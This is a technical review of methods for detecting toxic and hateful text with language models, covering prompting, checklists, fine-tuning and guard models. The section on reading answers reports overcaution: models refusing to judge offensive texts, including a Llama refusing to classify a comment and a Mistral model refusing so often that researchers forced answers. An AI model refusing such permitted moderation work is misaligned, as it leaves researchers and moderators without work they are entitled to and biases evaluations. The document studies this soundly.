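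These figures measure agreement with Perspective, because Perspective supplied the labels. A model that correctly recognised a veiled insult would be marked wrong if Perspective had missed it. For each attribute, the test used the 10,000 texts that Perspective rated most likely to have it and the 10,000 it rated least likely, which leaves out most of the hard cases. The improvement with model size is still convincing, because Perspective's mistakes can't easily explain why a larger model of the same family agrees with it more.

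### Generative classification

In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, Wang and Chang (2022) measured how likely a model would be to write a given text if told to write something toxic, and how likely if told to write something harmless, rather than asking the model about the text. This method is known as generative classification. One of their prompts asks for a text that contains an ethnic slur or toxic content, or that insults other people, and its counterpart asks for a text that does none of these.

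For a text of $T$ words $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a prompt $y$, the model's score is the sum of the log probabilities of each word, given the prompt and the words before it:

$$S(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid y, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability that the text is toxic then follows from comparing the two prompts:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \frac{e^{S(\text{toxic})}}{e^{S(\text{toxic})} + e^{S(\text{harmless})}}$$

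If "Badly argued, you clown" scored −24.0 after the toxic prompt and −25.5 after the harmless one, the result would be 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.82. This calculation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that toxic and harmless texts are equally common, which they aren't in most comment sections. Long comments also tend to get extreme scores on weak evidence, because small differences between the two prompts add up over the words. If every word of a 50-word comment scored 0.1 higher after the toxic prompt, the result would be above 0.99.

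This method is appealing because every word contributes to the judgement, whereas a yes/no question reduces it to a single word. Wang and Chang compared the methods using a large version of GPT-2 and human labels from three datasets: Social Bias Frames, HateXplain and a set of offensive tweets from a 2019 competition. The results were modest. The figures are macro-F1 scores, and random guessing scores about 0.50.

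| Method | Social Bias Frames | HateXplain | Offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of bad words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Yes/no probabilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generative | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Generative, with sample texts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The prompt in the last row also contained a few unlabelled texts from the same dataset, to show the model what kind of writing to expect. This version beat the yes/no question on every dataset, but a word list beat it on the tweets, probably because the dataset's creators had found many of them by searching for keywords. Wang and Chang also used the best prompt they had found for each dataset, which inflates the scores of both prompting methods. Their generative prompt for HateXplain mentioned insults to Black people. Macro-F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.39 with a prompt that asked only for "offensive or toxic content".

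When scored against human labels, larger GPT-2 models did better at the generative task but showed no clear improvement on the yes/no question. Schick and colleagues may therefore have found a clear trend for yes/no questions partly because their test was easier.

Current models handle direct questions far better. In *To Jev or Not?* (October 2026), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a definition of hate speech and asked it to judge each text. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on HateXplain and 0.98 on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to test specific skills, such as recognising that someone is condemning hate speech. There is now little reason to prefer generative classification, which also needs the probability of every word in the comment. Users can get those probabilities from an open model but usually not from a commercial one.

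### Reading the answer

Studies read a model's answer either from its probabilities or from the text it writes, and the two can disagree. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that older models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret, so researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers instead. However, a chat model often starts its reply with something other than the answer. For example, it might give "I" a probability of 0.90 as the first word, "Yes" 0.02 and "No" 0.01, and then write "I don't find this comment offensive." The self-diagnosis score would be 0.67, which indicates that the comment is offensive, although the model wrote that it wasn't.

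*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-word probabilities with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write. The probabilities also depended more on the prompt's layout than the written answers did, and favoured particular options more strongly. The paper casts particular doubt on using these probabilities for sensitive topics where a refusal is likely, which include offensive comments.

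Reading the judgement from the text of the reply also loses some answers, because a program usually searches the reply for the permitted answers and discards any reply that doesn't contain exactly one of them. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, when asked whether a text saying that women deserve harassment was toxic, replied that it could not generate toxic text. A program looking for "yes" or "no" would find neither, and one looking for the word "toxic" might count the refusal as a correct answer.

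The dropped texts may also differ from the rest. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered without an option letter, Yue and Vance dropped the whole conversation from their sample. Raters had called 9% of comments toxic in the 198 dropped conversations, compared with 7.5% in those they kept. The difference is small, but a study of a model that often refuses could lose many of the most toxic comments in its sample this way.

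Some researchers prevent refusals by forcing the model to answer. Paschalides and colleagues restricted the GPT models to a fixed output format and got a valid answer for every text. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, did something similar for a Mistral model because it refused so often. Forcing an answer keeps every text in the test but hides how often the model would have refused in normal use. A good study would report both the forced results and the refusal rate without forcing.

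### Effects of wording, definitions, examples and explanations

In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test of prompt wording. They asked three models to judge the toxicity of 3,480 social media comments, 595 of which raters had called toxic. Each model received 16 versions of the prompt, covering every combination of four choices: with or without a definition of toxicity, a label or a score from 0 to 1, with or without an explanation, and long or short wording. The table shows how each choice changed accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the other three.

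| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | PaLM 2 | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a definition | +3.7 | −1.6 | −7.2 |
| Ask for an explanation | −0.1 | −1.6 | −9.0 |
| Ask for a score instead of a label | −5.4 | −6.3 | +20.1 |
| Shorten the wording | −4.2 | −6.9 | −8.2 |

Only shortening the prompt clearly lowered accuracy for all three models. The rest of the table is harder to interpret because 83% of the comments were harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored 83%. PaLM 2 averaged 82% and ChatGPT 71%. When asked for a label, Falcon scored 17.7%, almost exactly what it would get by flagging every comment. It gained 20 points when asked for a score instead, probably because it flagged fewer comments, and there is little sign that it understood them better. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure, and PaLM 2 (0.73) and ChatGPT (0.65) both easily beat a program that flags nothing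 (0.45).

Asking for a score lowered accuracy for the two better models, but the main benefit of a score is that the user can move the threshold. The test didn't measure this benefit because the team had to turn each score back into a label to calculate accuracy.

Falcon flagged 92% of comments when asked to explain its answer and 78% when not. This is odd because the long prompts told the model to give its answer on the first line and its explanation on the second. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation came too late to help with the answer, and the request alone changed the labels.

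All three models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones follow instructions much more reliably, but definitions still have mixed effects. Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech and broke them down into 14 elements, such as the target, the form of communication and whether hate can be implicit. They built new definitions from these elements in consistent wording and gave them to three small open models. More detailed definitions helped with cases that needed finer distinctions, such as implicit hate, but the overall effect depended on the model and the dataset. The extra detail mainly reduced misses in some cases and false alarms in others.

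Paschalides and colleagues found much the same in 2026. They tested seven systems on four datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition. Most of the systems were small models that pick from a list of permitted answers and return a score for each. The definition significantly improved macro-F1 in eight of the 28 comparisons, lowered it in eight and made no clear difference in twelve. It often changed many individual decisions even when the overall score barely changed. For one four-billion-parameter model, it changed the labels of 21% of the texts in one dataset, correcting 7% and making 14% wrong. Even CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, agreed less with the dataset's labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition.

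Definitions may still matter. The raters who supplied the labels may not have followed the definition closely, so a model that applies it faithfully can score lower. The HateXplain definition was also a stand-in borrowed from an earlier dataset. Paschalides and colleagues always gave the GPT models a definition, so their test can't show whether the strongest models benefit from one. A site that wants to enforce its own rules still has to state them, but it should also label some comments by those rules and check that the model applies them.

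Worked examples and instructions for doubtful cases can also change how often a model flags text. A prompt in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) defines toxicity, tells the model to answer "no" if unsure, and gives one toxic and one harmless example ("I hate this weather"). The instruction to answer "no" if unsure should make the model flag less. In Wang and Chang's study, adding sample texts raised F1 for offensive posts in Social Bias Frames from 0.36 to 0.62 but lowered it for harmless ones from 0.71 to 0.57, probably because the model flagged more posts of both kinds.

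### xList-Hate: ten questions and a decision tree

A yes/no question about hate speech asks for several judgements at once: who the target is, whether the text attacks them, and whether the author means it. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, asked about these separately. They drew up ten questions from legal definitions, platform rules and academic work:

1. Does the text target a person or group because of a protected characteristic?
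2. Does it insult them or express contempt because of that characteristic?
3. Does it contain a slur or a negative stereotype about a group?
4. Does it dehumanise a group or portray it as a threat?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems, or accuse it of wrongdoing, because of its identity?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish harm on it?
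8. Does it call on other people to attack a group?
9. Does the author seem to mean the hateful message, as opposed to quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked, threatened or demeaned because of their identity?

The comment "Surprisingly well argued, for a woman" would probably get a yes for questions 1, 3 and 10 and a no for 4 to 8. Each question goes to the model in a separate request, so that finding a slur when answering one doesn't influence the answers to the others. The prompt explains what the question covers and gives worked examples, and the model writes a short justification before its yes or no. If the reply contains no readable answer, the program adds the opening of the answer to the end of the reply and picks whichever of "Yes" and "No" is more likely to come next. If the model refused to answer, that choice may reflect the refusal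 as much as the comment.

The ten yes/no answers can form 1,024 (2¹⁰) patterns, and a decision tree turns each pattern into a verdict. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no branches that a program learns from labelled posts. At each branch, the program picks the question that best separates hate speech from other posts. Girón and colleagues required each endpoint to contain at least 1% of the training posts. They had the program learn the rule instead of writing it by hand because datasets define hate speech differently.

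One decision tree labels a post as hate speech if it contains a slur or stereotype, the author means it, there is no threat, it dehumanises a group, and it doesn't blame the group for society's problems. The tree assigns this label because about 60% of the training posts that followed the same path were labelled hate speech. A moderator can read this path, which is an advantage over a bare score of 0.60.

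#### Results within and across datasets

Girón and colleagues tested eight open models, from a Llama with one billion parameters to a Gemma with 27 billion, on five datasets. Their first baseline was a direct yes/no question, scored with essentially the same ratio as self-diagnosis. The checklist had a higher AUC than this baseline in 37 of the 40 comparisons. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, for instance, the checklist raised AUC from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck. Two of the three exceptions came from the smallest model, which perhaps couldn't answer the ten questions reliably.

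The trees in this comparison learned only from other datasets, a sensible precaution. The checklist's gain over the direct question is large, but it can't all be credited to splitting the question, because the checklist also had help that the direct question lacked: worked examples, an explanation of each criterion and thousands of labelled posts for training the tree.

The second baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on a dataset's labels. The table shows the AUC of both methods, averaged over the eight models. "Same dataset" means the test posts came from the dataset used for training, and "other datasets" is the average over the remaining four.

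| Training dataset | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat the checklist on the training dataset. On other datasets, the two methods were close except after training on Measuring Hate Speech, when fine-tuning did better with all eight models. Across the three training sets, the checklist beat fine-tuning on other datasets in 8 of 24 comparisons. Its advantage was largest where fine-tuning scored very poorly. After training on HateXplain, the fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter Mistral scored 0.658 on other datasets, compared with 0.901 for the checklist.

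Girón and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the checklist is more robust. They rely mainly on relative AUC, which is a method's AUC on another dataset divided by its AUC on the training dataset. A method can therefore get a high relative AUC because it did poorly on the training dataset. With the smallest Llama trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist had an average relative AUC of 108% and fine-tuning had 99%, but their actual AUCs on other datasets were 0.684 and 0.851. A site with new kinds of comments would be better off with the fine-tuned model. A fairer conclusion is that the checklist's AUC drops less when the data change, partly because it starts lower.

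#### Which questions mattered

The trees relied most on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, the author's intent and calls for violence. They made little use of questions 1, 2 and 10, although the first two are the core of most definitions. Girón and colleagues suggest that the answers to these three are redundant, since a text that dehumanises a group nearly always has a target and a hostile tone. That is plausible for typical posts, but question 4 refers to "some group", so a tree that skips question 1 might also flag a post that dehumanises the supporters of a political party.

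Girón and colleagues also argue that the checklist is robust to labelling mistakes, but their examples are less persuasive than they think. One is a post in what appears to be African American English, containing a form of the N-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. The checklist classified the post as hate speech, the human raters did not, and Girón and colleagues treat the raters' label as an obvious mistake. The raters may instead have recognised that the slur was being used in this way. If so, the checklist consistently made the same kind of error as Perspective.

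The method is also slow, since each text needs ten answers. On one graphics card, the smallest model took 0.17 seconds per text and the largest took 2.7 seconds. The largest model took almost 30 hours to process the 39,568 posts from Measuring Hate Speech.

### Checklists with fixed rules

Paschalides and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether splitting the question helps. They asked ten systems either for a direct verdict or for answers to two or three narrower questions, giving the same definition of hate speech both times. A fixed rule combined the answers, with no training. For most datasets, a text counted as hate speech only if it targeted people because of their identity and was abusive. On three datasets, splitting the question significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, it lowered macro-F1 in 3 of 10 comparisons and improved it in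 none.

Most of the gains from splitting the question came from systems that had flagged far too much. One small Qwen model had called almost every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset hateful. Splitting the question removed 1,255 of its false alarms, and in 96% of those cases the model had found abuse but no attack on anyone's identity. But a rule that requires several yeses misses a hateful text whenever the model wrongly answers no to one of the questions. If a model answers each question correctly for 90% of hateful texts, and its errors are independent, it catches 81% of them with two questions and 73% with three. The worst case was a small model called Decider, whose recall on HateCheck fell from 76% to 17%.

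GPT-6 Sol did not benefit either. Its macro-F1 on HateXplain fell from 0.78 to 0.72, but for the opposite reason, as it caught more hateful posts and raised more false alarms. It must have answered yes to every part of the question for some posts that it had not called hate speech as a whole. This may be because a post can mention a group and be abusive without abusing anyone because of their group, and two separate yes answers don't show whether the abuse is about the group.

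This test used fewer questions than xList-Hate and no worked examples or learned tree, so it doesn't refute the earlier gains. But it makes it more likely that the examples and labelled data produced a good part of those gains. The best reason to use a checklist with a strong model is probably that a moderator can see which answer decided the verdict. But as Paschalides and colleagues point out, the moderator can't tell whether that answer was right unless people have also labelled the individual questions.

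## Training a language model to make the judgement

A developer with enough labelled texts can train the language model itself, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. This usually raises scores on similar texts, as it did when Girón and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the checklist. It is harder to tell whether the model has become better at recognising offensive text or has picked up the habits of one group of raters.

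### Two training targets

The model can learn to give each label a score, or it can learn to write the label as a word. The first approach uses a classification head, a small layer that takes the place of the part that predicts the next word. One training step on "Badly argued, you clown" works like this:

1. The model reads the comment and builds up a vector, its internal state, at each position. The head uses only the state at the final position, $h$. A language model reads from left to right, so no earlier position has taken in the whole comment.
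2. For each label $k$, the head multiplies $h$ by learned weights $w_k$ and adds a constant $b_k$. It then turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

3. The training program looks up the probability of the human label, $y$, and calculates the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{head}} = -\ln p_y$$

4. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next texts.

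If the raters called the comment offensive and the head gave that label a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20. At a probability of 0.90, it would be 0.11. The training data can be just a list of texts with one label each. A developer with little data or computing power can leave the language model unchanged and train only the head, which is called linear probing. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that linear probing on a large model, NV-Embed, worked better than fully training a smaller one, E5, when the test texts came from a different dataset than the training texts.

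Cross-entropy also pushes the scores towards true probabilities. Suppose a share $q$ of comments of some kind are offensive and the model gives every comment of that kind a score of $p$. The average loss is $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. But this holds only for texts like the training texts. A model trained many times on the same examples can become overconfident, and, as with Perspective, the odds shift when a comment section has less abuse than the training data.

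Some researchers use a threshold other than 0.5. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) sets it at the average predicted probability of hate. This helps when all the scores are too high or too low, but it would flag some comments even if none were hateful, because some scores are always above average.

The second approach is instruction tuning. Each training example now contains an instruction and a comment, together called $x$, and the desired answer $y$, such as "Yes". The model keeps its ability to write, and the loss adds up over the $T$ words of the answer:

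$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The words of the instruction and the comment don't count towards the loss, so the model isn't learning to write insults. In the self-diagnosis example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.12 and "No" had 0.28. If "Yes" is correct, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\ln 0.12 = -\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.30 = 0.92 + 1.20$$

The 1.20 is the loss a two-label head would have with the same preference for "Yes" over "No". The 0.92 comes from the probability the model gave to other words. Instruction tuning therefore teaches the model to give a valid answer as well as to choose the right one, and some of the tuned model's improvement over an untrained model may be unrelated to recognising offensive text.

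A model that writes the label as text can be trained on datasets with different labels, since "sexist" and "very toxic" are both just words. A classification head has a fixed set of outputs, so a new category needs new weights and new labelled texts. The head can't explain its scores, but it gives them directly and needs only one pass through the model. A model that writes its answer may produce something unusable, and the user has to recover a score from the word probabilities. It can write an explanation, but training on labels alone doesn't train it to do so, and each extra word takes another pass.

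### Adapters

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Most developers now freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, known as an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common type, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With $r = 32$, the adapter needs 262,144, or 1.6% as many. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights in four bits each.

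Adapters work with either training target. A site can also keep one copy of a language model and use several small adapters with it, perhaps one for its news comments and another for its sports forum.

### HIPPO: one model for 36 datasets

Most researchers have trained a separate model for each dataset. HIPPO, from August 2026, is a single model that covers a large part of the field. To train it, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, turned 36 English datasets into about 650,000 examples covering 61 tasks, with about a quarter of the examples coming from one of Jigsaw's competitions. They used QLoRA to train a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which took about a day on one high-end graphics card.

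Every example is written as a conversation. For a yes/no label, the model is asked, for example, whether the text "should be classified as" hateful, and it learns to write "yes" or "no". For a choice between categories, it learns to write a letter, which worked much better than writing the category's name. If a dataset labels first whether a post is hateful and then who the target is, the question about the target follows as another turn. The same format covers writing tasks, such as marking the toxic words in a comment, rewriting it politely or replying to hate speech.

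Edman and colleagues tested HIPPO on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets, scoring most of them with macro-F1. HIPPO averaged 70.3 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for models trained separately on each dataset, and beat them on 14 tasks. Combining datasets with overlapping categories seems to have helped. For example, one dataset's "derogation" is close to another's "discredit", and combined training reduced confusion involving both categories.

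HIPPO's average was also slightly above that of the best published systems for each task, which was 68.5, but three tasks account for its lead. On the other 14, the published systems averaged 71.3 and HIPPO 68.6. That is still good for a single small model, because some of the published systems combined several models and others were many times larger. GPT-5 mini averaged only 55.3, but its prompts contained no definitions or rater guidelines, so this result is weak evidence of how well a carefully prompted model would do.

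Size made a large difference at the lower end. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 71.7, while one with 0.6 billion averaged 29.4, partly because the smaller one often failed to write a valid answer.

The more important test uses a dataset the model has not trained on. Edman and colleagues compared three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the original Qwen model answered the questions without extra training. In the leave-one-out condition, they trained a new model on everything except one test dataset, then tested it on that dataset. In the full-training condition, they trained the model on the training portions of all the datasets.

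| Task | Zero-shot | Leave-one-out | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic or not (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Sexist or not (EDOS) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| Hateful or offensive, or neither (HASOC19) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| Hateful or not (HatEval19) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Offensive or not (OffensEval20) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Hate speech, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
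| Kind of sexism (EDOS) | 37.9 | 43.4 | 71.2 |
| Finer kind of sexism (EDOS) | 20.2 | 27.6 | 51.8 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

On the five yes/no tasks in the table, the average rose from 67.4 to 73.2 with leave-one-out training and to 78.2 with full training. Training on other datasets therefore accounted for just over half of the improvement, but leave-one-out training lowered the score on two of the five tasks.

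Unfamiliar labels were much harder. On the two tasks about kinds of sexism, leave-one-out training gave less than a quarter of the full improvement. The model had to decide whether a post was "animosity" or "derogation" without having seen how these raters used the words. Edman and colleagues didn't give it definitions, because many datasets don't publish them and because they worried that the model would use a fixed definition merely to identify the dataset. The result shows that a model can't reliably guess what an undefined label means, but not how well it would apply a definition.

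Full training, which was only in English, also made the Qwen model worse overall at classifying texts in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset largely avoided this loss.

### Offensiveness or the raters' habits?

On the yes/no tasks, leaving a dataset out of training removed a little under half of the benefit. If the model had only learned to imitate that dataset's raters, and not to recognise offensiveness, all of the benefit would have disappeared. Imitation doesn't explain all of the lost benefit either, because full training also teaches the model the topics and slang of the test texts.

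But HatEval19 illustrates the objection well. In one of its tasks, a post counts as targeted only if it is aimed at an individual, whereas other datasets also count posts aimed at a group. The original model's combined score on this task and a related one was 33.3. Leave-one-out training lowered it to 29.3, and full training raised it to 80.0. The model had learned a rule from the other datasets that was wrong for this one, and being better at recognising abuse in general would not have shown it which rule these raters followed.

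Datasets also differ in how often each answer is correct. About half of HatEval19's training posts on this question were targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in two other datasets. A model can learn these proportions and favour the more common answer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two older instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, flagged too few abusive texts. The study linked this to training data in which most answers were negative.

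A wrong flag rate would be fairly easy to fix with a new threshold, but poor transfer can't always be fixed that way. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) reports that BERT, a small language model from 2018, had an average AUC of only 0.672 when trained on one hate speech dataset and tested on others. It often ranked harmless texts above hateful ones, which a new threshold can't change. Training it on its own labels for the new texts reduced the AUC to 0.647, presumably because this reinforced its mistakes.

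Larger models seem to transfer better to unfamiliar datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings* found a clear improvement with size. The fine-tuned language models in the xList-Hate study also scored well above BERT's 0.672 on unfamiliar datasets, though this comparison is rough because the test datasets differed.

The objection is therefore partly right. A model learns something general about abuse from training, especially if the model is large and the datasets are varied, but it also learns what particular raters counted as abuse. A cleaner test would be to have two groups of raters label the same texts, then train a separate model on each group's labels. Any difference between the models would then come from the raters, not the texts.

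### Guard models that read a written policy

A site could avoid inheriting other people's rules by giving the model the site's own rules. It can do this with a guard model that reads a written policy along with each text, and can then change the rules without collecting new labels. Most guard models come from AI companies that wanted to check conversations with chatbots, so their training texts are often requests and replies instead of reader comments.

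*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's widely used guard model. The model's prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and then the numbers of any categories the text violates. The probability of the first word serves as a score.

A model trained on a single policy might memorise it and ignore the list of categories it is given. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed categories that a training text didn't violate and kept the answer the same. Other times they removed all the categories it did violate and changed the answer to "safe". The same hateful message could be unsafe under one list and safe under another, so the model had to read the list to get the answer right.

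Llama Guard did well on the category "Violence and Hate", which covers help with planning violence as well as slurs and hateful remarks. Inan and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

| System | User messages | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.666 | 0.725 |
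| Perspective | 0.578 | 0.558 |

Llama Guard had an advantage because the test examples came from the same collection as its training examples, and the same team had labelled both under the same policy. Perspective was built to score rude comments, not to recognise a request for help with an attack. Inan and colleagues partly compensated for this by excluding harmful texts from other categories when they tested the competing systems. The results are still better evidence of how well training fits a model to a policy than of which system recognises hate best.

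Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents three guard models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, that check one rule at a time. The hate speech policy covers slurs, dehumanising language and calls for discrimination, while harassment means malicious or abusive content aimed at another individual. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and a formula turns the two probabilities into a score. At a temperature setting of 1, it is

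$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes}) + \alpha}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No}) + 2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the setting in Google's tests, this is the self-diagnosis score. A positive $\alpha$ pulls the score towards 0.5, meaning "don't know", when yes and no both have very low probabilities. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.01 changes the score from 0.30 to about 0.31 if the probabilities of yes and no are 0.12 and 0.28, but to about 0.47 if they are 0.0012 and 0.0028.

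Google trained the models on 10,500 mostly machine-written examples that three raters had labelled. It also made copies that swapped one identity for another, such as "Japanese" for a different nationality, and kept the same labels. This should reduce the kind of identity bias found in Perspective, although Google warns that some differences between groups may remain.

On Google's own test set, which included 895 examples of hate speech and 239 of harassment, ShieldGemma beat GPT-4 in both categories. The comparison again favoured the developer's own model, because GPT-4 had no training on similar examples. GPT-4 also classified 76% of the hate speech as harassment. Google treats this as a weakness, but a slur aimed at one person could reasonably count as both.

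A readable policy can still leave some cases unclear. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, points out that ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur could fall under either rule. The model outputs only a probability, so a moderator can't see which rule it applied.

#### Models trained to follow any policy

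Newer guard models are meant to follow a much wider range of policies. One is CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter model from Chakrabarti and Willner's company, Zentropi. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training it on contradictory examples, so that the right label for a text depends on the policy that comes with it. They report that it matches or beats much larger models in seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and toxicity. However, Paschalides and colleagues found that definitions mostly made CoPE agree less with the labels. CoPE answers in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, but the same paper says that real-time filtering needs an answer within 100.

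OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text together and reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. A developer can check that reasoning and rewrite a rule that the model misinterpreted. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. According to the model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger open version has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each word, and it fits on a single high-end graphics card.

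OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get every label right. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was trained from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The training clearly helped, but the larger version still got at least one label wrong on more than half of the texts.

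The report's high scores for "hate" measure how often the model avoids writing hateful replies when somebody uses it as a chatbot, not how well it labels hate speech. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. In some areas, OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends only the texts they flag to its reasoning model. A site with plenty of labels and a stable policy may therefore be better off with a classification head.

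#### Independent tests on hate speech

*BELLS-O* (2026) compares guard models and general models on many kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts that five of these models caught in each of two categories.

| System | Hate speech | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 74.6 | 99.4 |
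| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 71.2 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 64.4 | 99.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.2 | 77.4 |

All five systems caught hate speech less often than any other kind of harm, so a guard model's overall score can make it look much better at this task than it is. The differences between the systems are less certain, because the hate speech category seems to contain only about 100 texts. Llama Guard's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 52%. The figures also leave out false alarms, which matter most for a strict setting. Qwen3Guard did best, but its policy is built in, so it may not suit a site with unusual rules. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's three-billion-parameter Shieldstral, one of the newest open guards, as taking a policy in the prompt.

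A test on ordinary social media posts was even less favourable to Llama Guard. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random. On the random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for its base model. Giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Gemini 3.5, a general model, reached 0.60 with the policy. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so these scores depend on about 27 posts, and the test covered sexual images and other harms as well as offensive text. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that training a model as a chatbot guard can make it worse at moderating a social network.

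The general models did benefit from detailed rules, which roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemma 4, an open model, was modestly slower with the full policy, processing 49 posts a minute compared with 61 when it had only short descriptions of the labels.

But a shared policy didn't remove all disagreement about rudeness. Gemma 4 labelled some posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. When asked for the relevant rules, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Even with a written policy, a person or model still has to decide which rule matters most. Majumdar and colleagues also found that, in their sample of already moderated posts, 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model.

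### Fitting a judge to its raters with soft prompts

Raters also have to interpret the rules, and a site may want a model that interprets them the way its own staff do. Soft prompt tuning can teach a model to do this from the staff's labels, using little compute. A model turns each word of a normal prompt into a vector. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that don't correspond to any words. The training program places them in front of the normal prompt and adjusts them until the model's answers match the labels, leaving the model unchanged.

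If $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the new vectors and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are those of the written prompt, the model receives

$$(p_1, \dots, p_m, e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

The loss is the same as in instruction tuning, but training changes only the $p$ vectors. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used 32 of these vectors with an eight-billion-parameter Llama. That comes to about 131,000 numbers, half as many as in the LoRA example for one weight matrix.

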